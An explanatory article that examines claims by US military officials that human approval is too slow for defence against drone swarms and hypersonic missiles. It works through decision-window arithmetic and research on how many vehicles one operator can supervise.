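# Drone swarms and hypersonic missile defence: is a human in the loop too slow?

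## What is the claim that a human in the loop is too slow, and who makes it?

A weapon has a human in the loop when it engages a target only after a person approves that engagement. Since at least 2021, American military officials have argued that an attack by a drone swarm or hypersonic missiles may be over before anyone has finished approving the defence. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, and hypersonic missiles fly faster than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre in flight. The officials argue that a defence against either has to be able to fire by itself. That would make it an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once somebody has activated it.

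The officials differ widely in how much they would delegate to machines, and they do not all mean the same thing by "too slow". Comparing their positions requires defining some terms.

### What the person would be approving

When a missile flies towards a warship, the ship's radar detects an object. Further radar returns let the computer build a track, a record of the object's position, speed and heading over time. The crew or the computer then has to identify the object (an anti-ship missile, a friendly helicopter, an airliner) and decide whether to shoot. If the decision is to shoot, the ship fires, its fire-control system guides the interceptor or corrects the gun's aim, and the sensors check whether the missile is still coming. These steps make up the engagement sequence. The ship may have to repeat some of them, since a miss puts the crew back at the decision with less time left.

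The last line of defence on US warships is often the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats by itself, and then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Kunstmann (2025) explained in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for one of the Navy's warfare centres, that the gun does this itself because the threat is seconds from impact and it is meant to respond faster than a person can react.

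If such a gun fires only when an officer presses a key, the officer is in the loop. If it fires by itself when a track meets its criteria, while the officer watches and can stop it, the officer is on the loop. If nobody can step in, the human is out of the loop. When the officer does nothing, whether from confusion, distraction or lack of time, a ship with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots. The difference between "on" and "out" can be very small, because an officer with a stop button and two seconds to make sense of a screen is probably on the loop in little more than name.

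### Swarms and hypersonic weapons

A large number of drones in the air at once need not be a swarm. The drones that have changed the course of the war in Ukraine, and those that Houthi militants aim at ships, are largely point-and-shoot weapons that individual combatants steer by remote control, according to Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024). The members of a swarm exchange information and adjust to one another. General John Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, the US Army's modernisation headquarters, described small drones flying in changing formations, "all talking to each other", in an interview for The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*

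The distinction between a swarm and a mass of drones matters to a defender who relies on jamming. In January 2021 Major General Sean Gainey, then director of the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, said that existing defences concentrated on drones with an operator and on cutting the link between them. He expected the threat to become autonomous, massed and swarming, according to the transcript in CSIS's *A New Strategy for Countering Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. A drone that needs no operator has no such link to cut. Coordination matters less to a defender who has to shoot the drones down, because two hundred separately piloted drones are still two hundred targets. Officials and reporters often call any mass of drones a "swarm", and much of what they say about swarms also applies to drones that aren't coordinated.

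"Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5, or about 1.7 kilometres per second near sea level. Long-range ballistic missiles have flown that fast for decades, but the word usually refers to weapons that also manoeuvre within the atmosphere for much of their flight, which makes it hard for the defender to work out early where they will come down. The two main kinds are glide vehicles and hypersonic cruise missiles. A glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, then released to glide to its target without an engine. Examples are Russia's Avangard and the vehicle carried by China's DF-17 missile. A hypersonic cruise missile holds its speed with an air-breathing engine, typically a scramjet, which burns fuel in air that is still moving through it at supersonic speed.

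News reports usually add a third kind, the aeroballistic missile, such as Russia's air-launched Kinzhal. It is very fast and can manoeuvre somewhat, but it follows a more predictable path than a glide vehicle, and specialists often leave it out of the hypersonic category. When a defence is reported to have shot down "a hypersonic missile", it matters which of the three kinds it was.

### Murray and the hundred drones

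On 25 January 2021, Murray told a webinar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the Pentagon may have to relax its rules on human control to defeat drones that often move too fast for soldiers to track. A short item on the Lifeboat Foundation's website reports the claim without his name or the full date, attributing it to the Army's "top modernization official" speaking on "Monday". The date is given on the CSIS event page, *Project Convergence and Army Modernization* (2021), and in the Army's own account by Olderog (2021), *AFC highlights Project Convergence, latest initiatives*, which omits his remark about drone swarms.

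Murray's quoted words are more tentative than the item suggests. Osborn's *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense* has the fullest version, though it dates the webinar a day late. Murray allowed that a person may have to make the first decision against a swarm, and then said, "I'm just not sure that any human can keep up". He also asked how much human involvement "non-lethal decisions" need, by which he seems to have meant shooting at unmanned machines. The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible*, published the day after the webinar, quotes him as calling the matter "not impossible, but harder" when the drones are small and swarming. The phrase about relaxing the rules is the reporter's paraphrase in both the Lifeboat item and the Defense Post article.

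Later that year, Murray gave an example at a conference on the law of armed conflict. Asia Times reported that he asked the audience to imagine a hundred drones three kilometres away, some of them armed and others sensing, jamming or handling command and control. He asked whether a person could pick out which ones to engage and then make "100 individual engagement decisions". *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, from the Association of the United States Army, includes the same passage, along with his question whether a human is necessary at all when the target is a machine. But he said a human has to be part of the decision when the lethal effect is against another human being.

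That distinction only works if a system that fires freely at unmanned targets can correctly identify them. According to a note at the end of the Asia Times article, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode killed three American and British pilots by mistake in 2003.

Murray was comparing the machine with a staff meeting, which is about the slowest kind of human loop. In Afghanistan, he recalled, commanders made life-and-death decisions around a map board, with a military lawyer present who always had a say. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that chances for that kind of discussion "will be few and far between" in future. But one trained operator with a key to press is far quicker than a meeting. In Project Convergence, a series of Army trials that Murray used as an example, software detected possible targets in satellite images and passed the data to artillery in tens of seconds, where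 the traditional process takes tens of minutes. A person still approved each order before it went to the guns, so nearly all of the saving came from automating the steps around the decision. Tens of seconds may still be too long for a swarm at three kilometres, but the trials don't support the idea that the approval itself causes the delay.

### Pelini and Gainey on drone defence

Colonel Marc Pelini worked on capabilities and requirements in the counter-drone office that Gainey directed. His remarks come from a Defense Department news release of 3 February 2021, which survives in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. "[W]e don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop," Pelini said. Under the policy as he described it, a person had to authorise the engagement at some point within the decision cycle. He wanted the system to work as fast as possible against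 hundreds or potentially thousands of drones, and mentioned two ways to do this. The system could offer the operator ready-made solutions for each shot, which would give the human faster help while keeping them in the loop, or it could operate within a set of parameters. Pelini did not say which he preferred, and treated the choice as a question for policy.

By August 2025 Gainey was a lieutenant general and head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command. At a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, he said that he would like a defence that can discriminate the threat, positively identify it and then "auto-select" the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability (jamming, for instance). "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he added. Defense One's report, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, presents this as a call for defences that destroy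 drones and missiles without involving a human. That is a natural reading, but the quoted sentence covers only identifying the target and choosing the weapon, not firing it. "Act first, ask later" is the headline writer's phrase. Gainey gave a higher priority to getting more sensors, intelligence and people for the job.

### Michael's ninety seconds

The hypersonic half of the claim, in its current form, comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Michael used two scenarios in contract talks with the AI company Anthropic, which disputes his account, and made both public in March 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, traced the missile scenario to a private exchange in early December 2025.

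Michael's figure of 90 seconds exists in more than one version. In the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he described a Chinese hypersonic missile coming up and said "you've got 90 seconds before it separates". After that there are decoys, and the defender no longer knows which object is the payload. He wanted to hit the missile from space, as part of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The 90 seconds therefore seem to fall during the missile's climb, while rocket and payload are still one object. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026) published the same day, the scenario was a missile barrage already coming in at hypersonic speeds, with 90 seconds to act. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* shortened the podcast version to 90 seconds to respond to the missile. A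 reader of either of these last two accounts could easily take the figure for the time until impact rather than the time until the missile separates.

Michael gave two reasons why a person could not do the job. People react too slowly, and a human "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" between the payload and everything around it. The second reason would apply however much time the operator had. It supports letting software identify the target, but does not settle who should approve the shot.

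In the drone scenario, hundreds of drones descend on a military base at night while everyone is asleep, and a laser that uses AI could shoot them down. On the podcast, Michael asked who could oppose that. The scenario is weak evidence about human speed because the people in it are off duty, and a base that expects such an attack can keep a crew on watch. That crew would still have to deal with the number of drones, which was Murray's point five years earlier.

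Michael asked for less autonomy than the two scenarios might suggest. He argued that the degree allowed should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In his view, a laser that misses a drone does little harm and an interception in space is also low-risk, but he would accept less risk in a densely populated area. He said the Pentagon was "not even close" to launching a system that puts civilians at real risk.

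All four men speak for the American military and held posts that involved modernising its forces or developing defences of this kind. They know the problem well, and they also have programmes to justify. In these remarks, they supported the claim with scenarios and professional judgement, but none cited a trial in which a human operator had been too slow. Their argument is a reasonable start, but it still needs numbers.

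### Delay, numbers and attention

The statements above run together three different problems, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the others.

Michael's missile, like the missile that the Phalanx faces, poses a problem of delay because a single target arrives too fast. The constraint is the decision window, the time between having a usable track and the last moment at which firing can still succeed. If one approval takes longer than the window, a human in the loop fails even with nothing else to do. Extra operators do not help, but earlier detection does, as does any automation that gives the operator a clear picture sooner.

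The difficulty with Murray's hundred drones is their number. One operator might have plenty of time to approve a shot at any single drone, but approving a hundred in turn, at three seconds each (a figure chosen only for illustration), would take five minutes. Extra operators would help here, at least in principle. So would a single approval for the whole group, which is close to the "first decision" that Murray was willing to leave to a person. His argument is therefore much stronger against approving every shot separately than against human approval as such.

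A saturation attack, one with more simultaneous targets than the defence can handle, can also succeed by exhausting the defence's interceptors, however quickly its operators react. In *Countering the Swarm* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, warned that massed Chinese drone attacks could overwhelm American forces that lack "deep magazines" of counter-drone weapons. Automatic firing does not help a battery that has run out of interceptors, and it may even make the battery run out sooner.

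The problem of attention arises for the side operating the drones when it has too many to steer. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer in the US Air Force, described it in December 2026 while discussing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. He said of operators in general that the cognitive load was "literally overwhelming" them. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight such drones per crewed fighter. If eight are a worry, one person plainly cannot direct each drone in a swarm of hundreds. Cropsey's remedy was to give the person who makes the lethal decisions a simpler display and simpler choices, and he did not propose removing that person.

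Michael assumed that AI will control drone swarms "to some degree or another". He also mentioned a separate reason for autonomy that is often confused with slowness. In Ukraine, he said, a drone that loses its connection to jamming may begin to search a defined area for the person it was sent to find. Even a fast operator could not control the drone in that case, because they have no way to reach it.

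Delay and numbers are problems in defence, where the targets are mostly missiles and drones. Attention can be a problem in attack, as it is for the drone searching its assigned area for a person. Murray's question about non-lethal decisions and Michael's point about the harmless miss both apply only when the target is a machine, so neither is a reason to let a swarm choose which people to strike, even if the swarm is hard to steer.

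## How much time does an attack leave for a human decision?

A person deciding whether to shoot gets only the time that the rest of the engagement sequence leaves over. The clock starts when a sensor detects the attacker. Building a track and working out what the object is use up the first part of the time, and the interceptor needs the last part to fly out and meet its target. The decision window is what remains:

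> Decision window = time to impact at detection − time to form a track and identify the object − time before impact by which the interceptor must launch

If the window is zero or less, the defence fails even if a machine makes the decision. Automatic firing makes a difference only when the window is positive but shorter than a person needs to decide.

For a radar on the ground or on a ship, the time to impact at detection has an upper limit, because the curve of the Earth hides anything below the horizon. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, which reproduces a page of an electronic warfare handbook, gives the usual rule of thumb. It treats the Earth as having 4/3 of its real radius, to allow for the effect of the atmosphere on radar waves. 3roam's *Radio Horizon Calculator (with Examples)* has the metric version:

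> Distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√target height in metres + √radar height in metres)

The time left for a human decision depends heavily on how high the missile flies. If it flies four times as high, it comes into view of a ground-level radar twice as far away.

### A missile at two kilometres per second

If a hypersonic missile flies at an altitude of 40 km straight towards a ground-level radar, it crosses the radar's horizon 4.12 × √40,000 = 824 km away. At a constant 2 km/s (a little over Mach 6), it covers that distance in 412 seconds, or nearly seven minutes.

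Suppose the defenders want to hit the missile 50 km out, with an interceptor that averages 1.5 km/s. The missile will be 50 km away 25 seconds before impact. The interceptor takes about 33 seconds to get there, so it has to launch about 58 seconds before impact. That leaves 412 − 58 = 354 seconds for tracking, identifying and deciding.

But the radar may lack the power to detect the missile at the horizon, or hills may block its view. If it first detects the missile at 150 km, impact is 75 seconds away and the same subtraction leaves 17 seconds. The table gives the results for several detection distances, with everything else unchanged.

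| Distance at detection | Time to impact | Time left for tracking, identifying and deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 824 km (the horizon) | 412 s | 354 s |
| 400 km | 200 s | 142 s |
| 180 km | 90 s | 32 s |
| 150 km | 75 s | 17 s |
| 117 km | 58 s | none |

The 400 km row is probably the most realistic for a good radar. *Hypersonic Weapons*, Wright and Tracy's technical study of how vulnerable gliders are to missile defences, estimated that ground-based radars could detect gliders with ranges of up to a few thousand kilometres at distances of about 400 km or more.

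The sensor largely determines whether a person has time to decide. Reducing the detection range from 400 km to 150 km shortens the decision window by 125 seconds. Changing the interceptor has much less effect. Wright and Tracy put the speeds of two versions of the Patriot PAC-3 interceptor at about 1.4 and 1.8 km/s, and using either figure instead of 1.5 km/s changes the window by less than six seconds. Tracking also takes up a much larger share of the window when detection comes late. If the radar and crew need ten seconds to form a track and identify the object (an illustrative figure), a 354-second window shrinks to 344 seconds and a 17-second window to 7.

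The defenders can gain time by letting the missile come closer. If they plan to hit it 20 km out, they can launch the interceptor as late as 23 seconds before impact. After detecting the missile at 150 km, they would then have about 52 seconds before they must launch, compared with 17 if they plan to hit it at 50 km. But they would probably get only one try. If they first try at 50 km and miss, they have 25 seconds left. If they take five seconds to notice the miss and fire again, the next interceptor meets the missile about 17 km out. Each further second spent getting a new approval brings that meeting point almost a kilometre closer. The crew can avoid this delay by approving follow-up shots when it first approves the target.

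Chierici (2025), in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, an article on the ethics of AI in air and space power, wrote that a hypersonic missile can leave people "virtually no window to verify the threat". This is fair for a missile detected at 150 km, especially after subtracting the time needed to track it. It is wrong for detection at 400 km, which leaves about two minutes, and for detection at the horizon, which leaves several.

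### What the constant speed leaves out

Defenders have somewhat longer than the table indicates, because it divides the distance by the missile's speed at detection, and missiles slow down before impact. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated the flight of a long-range glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. A glider that began at 6 km/s had lost half its speed after 6,000 km. It slows further in its final dive through thicker air, and so does a hypersonic cruise missile, whose engine can't make up for the drag there.

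Wright and Tracy calculate that a glider flies level at about 28 km at Mach 5 and about 38 km at Mach 10, so a glider at 40 km would be going considerably faster than the 2 km/s assumed in the example. At 38 km and Mach 10 (about 3.1 km/s at that height), detection at the horizon leaves about three and a half minutes for tracking, identifying and deciding, rather than nearly six. At 28 km and Mach 5, it leaves about six and a half minutes. Both figures are on the low side because they still assume that the glider never slows.

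A glider that turns flies a longer path and loses speed, which gives the defenders more time, but turning also makes its destination harder to predict. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Air Force's Air University, pointed out that defenders who know where a ballistic missile came from can largely work out where it will land, while a glider can manoeuvre and even skip along the edge of the atmosphere. A battery's crew might have a good track for minutes and still not know whether the glider is heading for the area they protect, so they could spend some of the 354 seconds waiting to find out.

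The institute went further and called it "seemingly impossible" for radars to track a glider continuously, because it passes so quickly from one radar's field of view to the next. Wright and Tracy thought that ground radars should be able to track gliders well enough to engage them. They have the stronger case for a missile flying towards the radar, which stays in view for minutes even at 2 km/s. The institute's worry is more plausible for a glider that flies across a chain of radars, each of which sees it briefly and has to pass the track on. Satellites that detect heat can give more warning in either case.

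### Published warning times

The best-known published comparison of warning times comes from a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes the figures. A radar on the surface of a smooth Earth would detect a ballistic warhead with a range of 3,000 km about 12 minutes before impact, but a hypersonic glider only about 6 minutes before. The radar can see the ballistic warhead from much further away because the warhead arcs high above the atmosphere, while the glider flies low and stays below the horizon for longer.

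Six minutes is close to the 412 seconds in the worked example. Subtracting the same 58 seconds for the interceptor leaves about five minutes for tracking, identifying and deciding. RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017), which announced the report's publication, raised a concern broader than air defence. It warned that the spread of these missiles beyond the three countries would make strategic war more likely. Six minutes is very little time for a government to work out whether it is under nuclear attack and how to respond, but it is quite long for a trained crew that only has to approve an interceptor. The figure therefore supports worries about hasty retaliation much better than the claim that an operator cannot keep up.

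Tracy and Wright concluded that hypersonic missiles were unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time a defender has to respond. Their finding differs from RAND's because they looked at intercontinental flights and included the satellites that the United States and Russia use to watch for launches. Over those distances, a glider took longer to arrive than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual. RAND's figures of 12 and 6 minutes are for a radar on the ground without satellite warning. A country or ship without access to such satellites is in the same situation, and loses about half its warning time when the attacker switches from a ballistic warhead to a glider.

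For ships, the Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) estimated that defences have one-fifth as much time against a hypersonic cruise missile as against a traditional one, because the hypersonic missile covers the distance in ten minutes or less. This ratio of flight times is the right comparison if the ship learns of both missiles at launch. If the ship has to rely on its own radar, a missile's altitude can matter more than its speed.

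A slow missile can leave a ship's crew less time than a hypersonic one if it flies low enough to stay below the horizon until it is close. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water, a traditional missile skimming the sea at a height of 5 metres comes over the horizon about 28 km away and, at 0.3 km/s, arrives about 90 seconds later. Navies have faced sea-skimming missiles for decades. China's Xingkong-2, a hypersonic cruise missile, reportedly flew at 29–30 km and up to Mach 6 in a 2018 test, according to Wright and Tracy. At 30 km and Mach 6, it would come over the same ship's horizon more than 700 km away, nearly seven minutes before impact, though the radar might well fail to detect it that far out and the ship may be unable to hit it in any case.

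### Where the ninety seconds fall

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has since clarified what the 90 seconds in his missile scenario refer to. He told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that he hoped a space-based interceptor could hit the missile within 90 seconds of launch, while it is still in one piece, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. So the 90 seconds run from launch to separation. That length is plausible, since Wright and Tracy put the powered part of the flight at about a minute and a half for the missiles they studied.

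The decision-window formula still works if separation replaces impact as the deadline. The defenders have to subtract from the 90 seconds the time a satellite needs to detect and track the rocket and the time the interceptor needs to reach it. The older American warning satellites sweep the Earth every 10 seconds, according to Tracy and Wright, so three observations of a rocket take at least 20 seconds. If the interceptor then needs 40 seconds (again an illustrative figure), 30 seconds remain for a decision. If it needs 70, no time remains, and automating the decision would not help. Newer satellites scan more often, and a denser fleet of interceptors would have one closer to the launch. Both would leave more time for a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

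Michael told Pirate Wires that it is impractical to put people in space to see, target and shoot the missile in the time available. That is true, but the person approving the shot can be on the ground, and a radio link to the ground adds a fraction of a second for each relay. The case for leaving the person out depends on how much of the 90 seconds the satellites and the interceptor use, and Michael gave no figures for either.

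SecurityWeek's shortened version can be read to mean that the 90 seconds are the time until impact. In the worked example, that would correspond to detection at 180 km and leave 32 seconds, minus tracking time. A crew on watch with a clear picture might be able to handle one missile in that time, but there would probably not be time to telephone a superior.

### A hundred drones

Drones are much slower than hypersonic missiles, but they are small and fly low, so defenders often detect them late. Suppose 100 drones approach at 50 m/s (180 km/h), a radar detects them all at 5 km, and the defenders have to stop them before they come within 500 metres. The defenders have 90 seconds, the time the drones take to cover 4,500 metres. This matches Michael's figure only by coincidence.

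If a person needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, one operator can handle 18 drones in 90 seconds. A hundred drones would therefore need six operators in that time, unless one approval covers the whole raid. Providing six operators would be hard for a small base but possible for a large ship or an airfield.

The example favours the defenders because it assumes the operators can use all 90 seconds. If tracking and identification take 15 seconds and the interceptors need another 10 to reach their targets, 65 seconds remain. Each operator can then approve 13 shots, so the defence needs eight operators. Detection distance again makes a large difference. At the three kilometres in General Murray's example of a hundred drones, operators have 50 seconds under the original assumptions. That is enough for ten approvals each, so the defence needs ten operators. At two kilometres, it needs 17.

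Adding operators also gets harder as their number grows. The targets have to be divided up so that operators don't all pick the same drone, and in 50 seconds software would more or less have to do that. Each operator would then be approving a shot every five seconds without a break, based on what the screen displays. Even if the operators could keep up, it is doubtful that these approvals would amount to decisions.

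However, a raid can be spread over hours. A Task & Purpose article on the destroyer USS Carney's Red Sea deployment mentions that the Houthis fired twelve one-way attack drones and two land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one target every 43 minutes. The targets may have come in bunches, but at the rate assumed above, one operator could approve 14 shots in 70 seconds. The number of drones becomes a problem for human approval only when many arrive within the same minute or two.

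### How long people take

The five seconds per approval is an assumption, and good measurements to replace it are hard to find. Laboratory reaction times are of little help. An alert adult takes about a quarter of a second to press a key when a light comes on, and somewhat longer when choosing among several keys. An operator also has to identify the track, check that it isn't friendly or civilian, and be confident enough to fire, which takes much longer.

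Accounts from combat mostly describe, in loose terms, how much time crews had. CBS News reported from the Red Sea that crew members often had "only seconds" to decide whether to engage an incoming drone or ballistic missile and which weapon to use. Task & Purpose wrote that the Carney's team had to detect the missile threat and decide how to engage it "within literal seconds". Neither gives a number, but the accounts are some evidence against the strong form of the claim that people are too slow, since the four American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen anti-ship ballistic missiles by the time of the CBS report. The evidence would be better if it were clear how much of the work the ships' computers had done.

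That share may have been large. According to an article by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group), the Aegis combat system on American destroyers compresses the steps from detection to engagement "into seconds", while human supervisors can intervene or override its automatic pairing of weapons with targets. In the same article, ARI discusses a minimum decision time of five seconds and warns that it would put the United States at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. The worked examples suggest that the effect of such a minimum depends heavily on the situation, since five seconds is a negligible part of 354 seconds but almost a third of 17. If the rule applied separately to each of a hundred drones, it would also create the staffing problem described above.

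The clearest measurement of human decisions under time pressure comes from a US Air Force wargame that tested planning rather than single shots. Chierici describes how officers from allied countries played through a major conflict twice, once with traditional methods and once with AI software that suggested courses of action. With the software, they dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many workable solutions in the same time. The officers still checked and chose every option, and the Air Force's analysis found that the software made errors at about the same rate as humans. The result suggests that a person in the loop can go considerably faster when software prepares the choices, though it can't be converted into seconds per shot. Any estimate of human speed should therefore specify what tools the person is using.

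Having minutes doesn't guarantee a good decision, either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. Chierici cites the crew's misreading of radar data as an example of how automated aids can contribute to fatal errors of perception. Chierici also notes that a weapon flying above Mach 5 produces data very different from an airliner's, which may make this mistake less likely in hypersonic defence. Speed doesn't identify an attacking drone in the same way, since a light aircraft or a friendly drone may also be flying at 50 m/s.

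## Can one person direct a large swarm of air and ground vehicles?

The operator of a drone swarm can run short of attention, because one vehicle may get stuck, lose its way or find something that needs a decision while the operator is busy with another. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can manage.

### How fan-out works

The idea dates from the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the operator then needs to get it going again. In slightly rearranged form, their equation is:

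> Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The added one is the vehicle that the operator is dealing with while the others run by themselves.

If a drone can search by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of instruction, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. Instructing all seven in turn takes 140 seconds, so the operator returns to the first drone just as it needs help again.

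This schedule has no slack and assumes switching between drones takes no time. Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* divides interaction time into four parts: noticing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. If the 20 seconds cover only the last two parts, and the first two take another 10 seconds, the fan-out drops to 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

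Two or three drones may also need help at once, and all but one of them have to wait. If the intervals between calls and the time per call both vary randomly around these averages (exponentially, the usual assumption in queueing theory), each of five drones waits about 37 seconds per call, and on average one of the five is idle at any moment. With three drones, the average wait is about 14 seconds. If the drones can't safely wait longer than that, perhaps because they are low on battery or within range of enemy fire, the operator can manage three rather than seven.

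In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modelled how waiting limits the number of unmanned aircraft one operator can control. They included the time before an operator realises that a vehicle needs attention. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator steps in only for exceptions, this delay alone cut capacity by 36% compared with a model without waiting. A human on the loop is in much the same position, because they give few commands but may still notice a problem late.

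Fan-out also depends on the robot and the terrain. Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race through simulated mazes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. With robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles, players kept an average of 9.1 active when the obstacle density was 22%, but only 5.1 when it was 35%. With robots that stopped at whatever they hit, the averages were 1.8 and 1.5. Tripling the speed of these simple robots cut the fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so a player could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

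Trust also mattered. In earlier trials, players often doubted that the robots could sort out small problems, so they gave them short, easy goals and spent more attention on them than the robots needed. Operators would probably trust real robots less, because real robots crash and the simulated ones never did.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In November 2021 DARPA held the last of six field exercises in a mock town built for urban combat training at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, they concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

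The swarm consisted of wheeled rovers and several models of drone, all small commercial machines that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. On 16 November the team laid out 81 drones and 10 rovers, and later added 30 simulated vehicles that the commander handled in the same way as the real ones. The commander deployed 74 different vehicles in the first 35 minutes, all real, and 103 over the full two-hour shift, including simulated ones. Both totals count every vehicle deployed at some point, so fewer may have been moving at any one time.

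The commander worked in a room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature model of the town, with symbols for the vehicles and what they had found. The mission was to gather intelligence and to locate and secure a high-value target, while avoiding or disabling hostile forces and explosives.

Most commands were for groups of vehicles. Before a shift, the team prepared a mission plan in phases, and the commander triggered each phase with a signal. Between phases, the commander issued "tactics", such as surveying a building, going to a location, stopping or returning to the launch area. Software chose suitable vehicles unless the commander named them, and each vehicle planned its own route. The opening plan on 16 November contained eight tactics, each for several vehicles. In Oregon State University's account of the study, Adams compared the commander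 to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap and a microphone and put a noise meter on the table. Neural networks turned heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise into scores for mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. Every five seconds, their algorithm combined these with a figure for visual workload into an overall score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3.1%, reached that threshold (the paper gives 3.2%).

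Overload was more frequent than average in some periods. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when distinguished visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles out as possible, 16.2% of the estimates were in overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four and a quarter minutes and came the next day, with only 30 simulated vehicles in use. The radio network had been failing, the team was restarting the system, and the commander was struggling to get any commands through.

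The number of vehicles explains little of the pattern across shifts. The table gives six of the twelve, with the vehicle numbers planned beforehand.

| Shift (November 2021) | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00, indoors because of rain | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10:00, visitors' day | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
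| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30, two commanders, one measured | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The highest rate of overload occurred in a hotel conference room, with 26 simulated vehicles. These comparisons are rough because the commander, the task and the weather varied, and because the team had no speech recordings on the 11th and used a model's average instead. But they suggest that what the commander had to do at a given moment affected overload more than the size of the swarm did.

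The 3.1% figure is uncertain. The headset could not track eye movements, so the researchers took visual workload from an existing model of one person supervising a single aircraft. That estimate is probably too low for somebody watching a hundred symbols. But the researchers also concluded that stress had made physical workload look too high by raising the commanders' heart rates. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the estimates.

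Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Colleagues changed batteries, watched for accidents and revived drones that the exercise had put out of action, and at times a team member told the commander which tactics to issue. The study is good evidence that one highly trained person can issue all the commands to a swarm of about this size, but it does not show that one person can run the whole operation.

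### What group commands gain and lose

Fan-out is the number of things an operator can manage separately. If each of those is a group of 20 drones that divide a task among themselves, an operator with a fan-out of five can direct a hundred drones. Assigning an area to search or calling a prepared play also lets one operator direct many vehicles, because giving the command takes about the same effort however many vehicles carry it out.

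One operator can direct a large swarm only if individual vehicles rarely need help. Suppose each of a hundred vehicles needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention once an hour. That takes 3,000 of the 3,600 seconds in the hour, before any planning. If each needs it twice an hour, the total is 6,000 seconds, which is more than one operator has.

One of the OFFSET commanders described feeling "red lined" when forced to keep choosing vehicles one by one. In some early shifts, the software that assigned vehicles to tactics picked both real and simulated drones. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew in the launch area, so the commander had to search for simulated ones and select them individually. This removed the benefit of the group command, which had saved effort because it didn't matter which drone went.

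The prepared plans were also rigid. The same commander found that using them took fairly little work, but had no real way to change a plan in response to new intelligence or threats, and had to create new tactics instead. This raised the workload, especially when the commander had to specify particular vehicles. An enemy who does something unexpected could therefore remove much of the advantage of a prepared plan.

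An operator who commands groups also knows less about each vehicle. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that displayed a miniature city and supervised simulated drones inspecting five buildings. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions, in varying order. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening.

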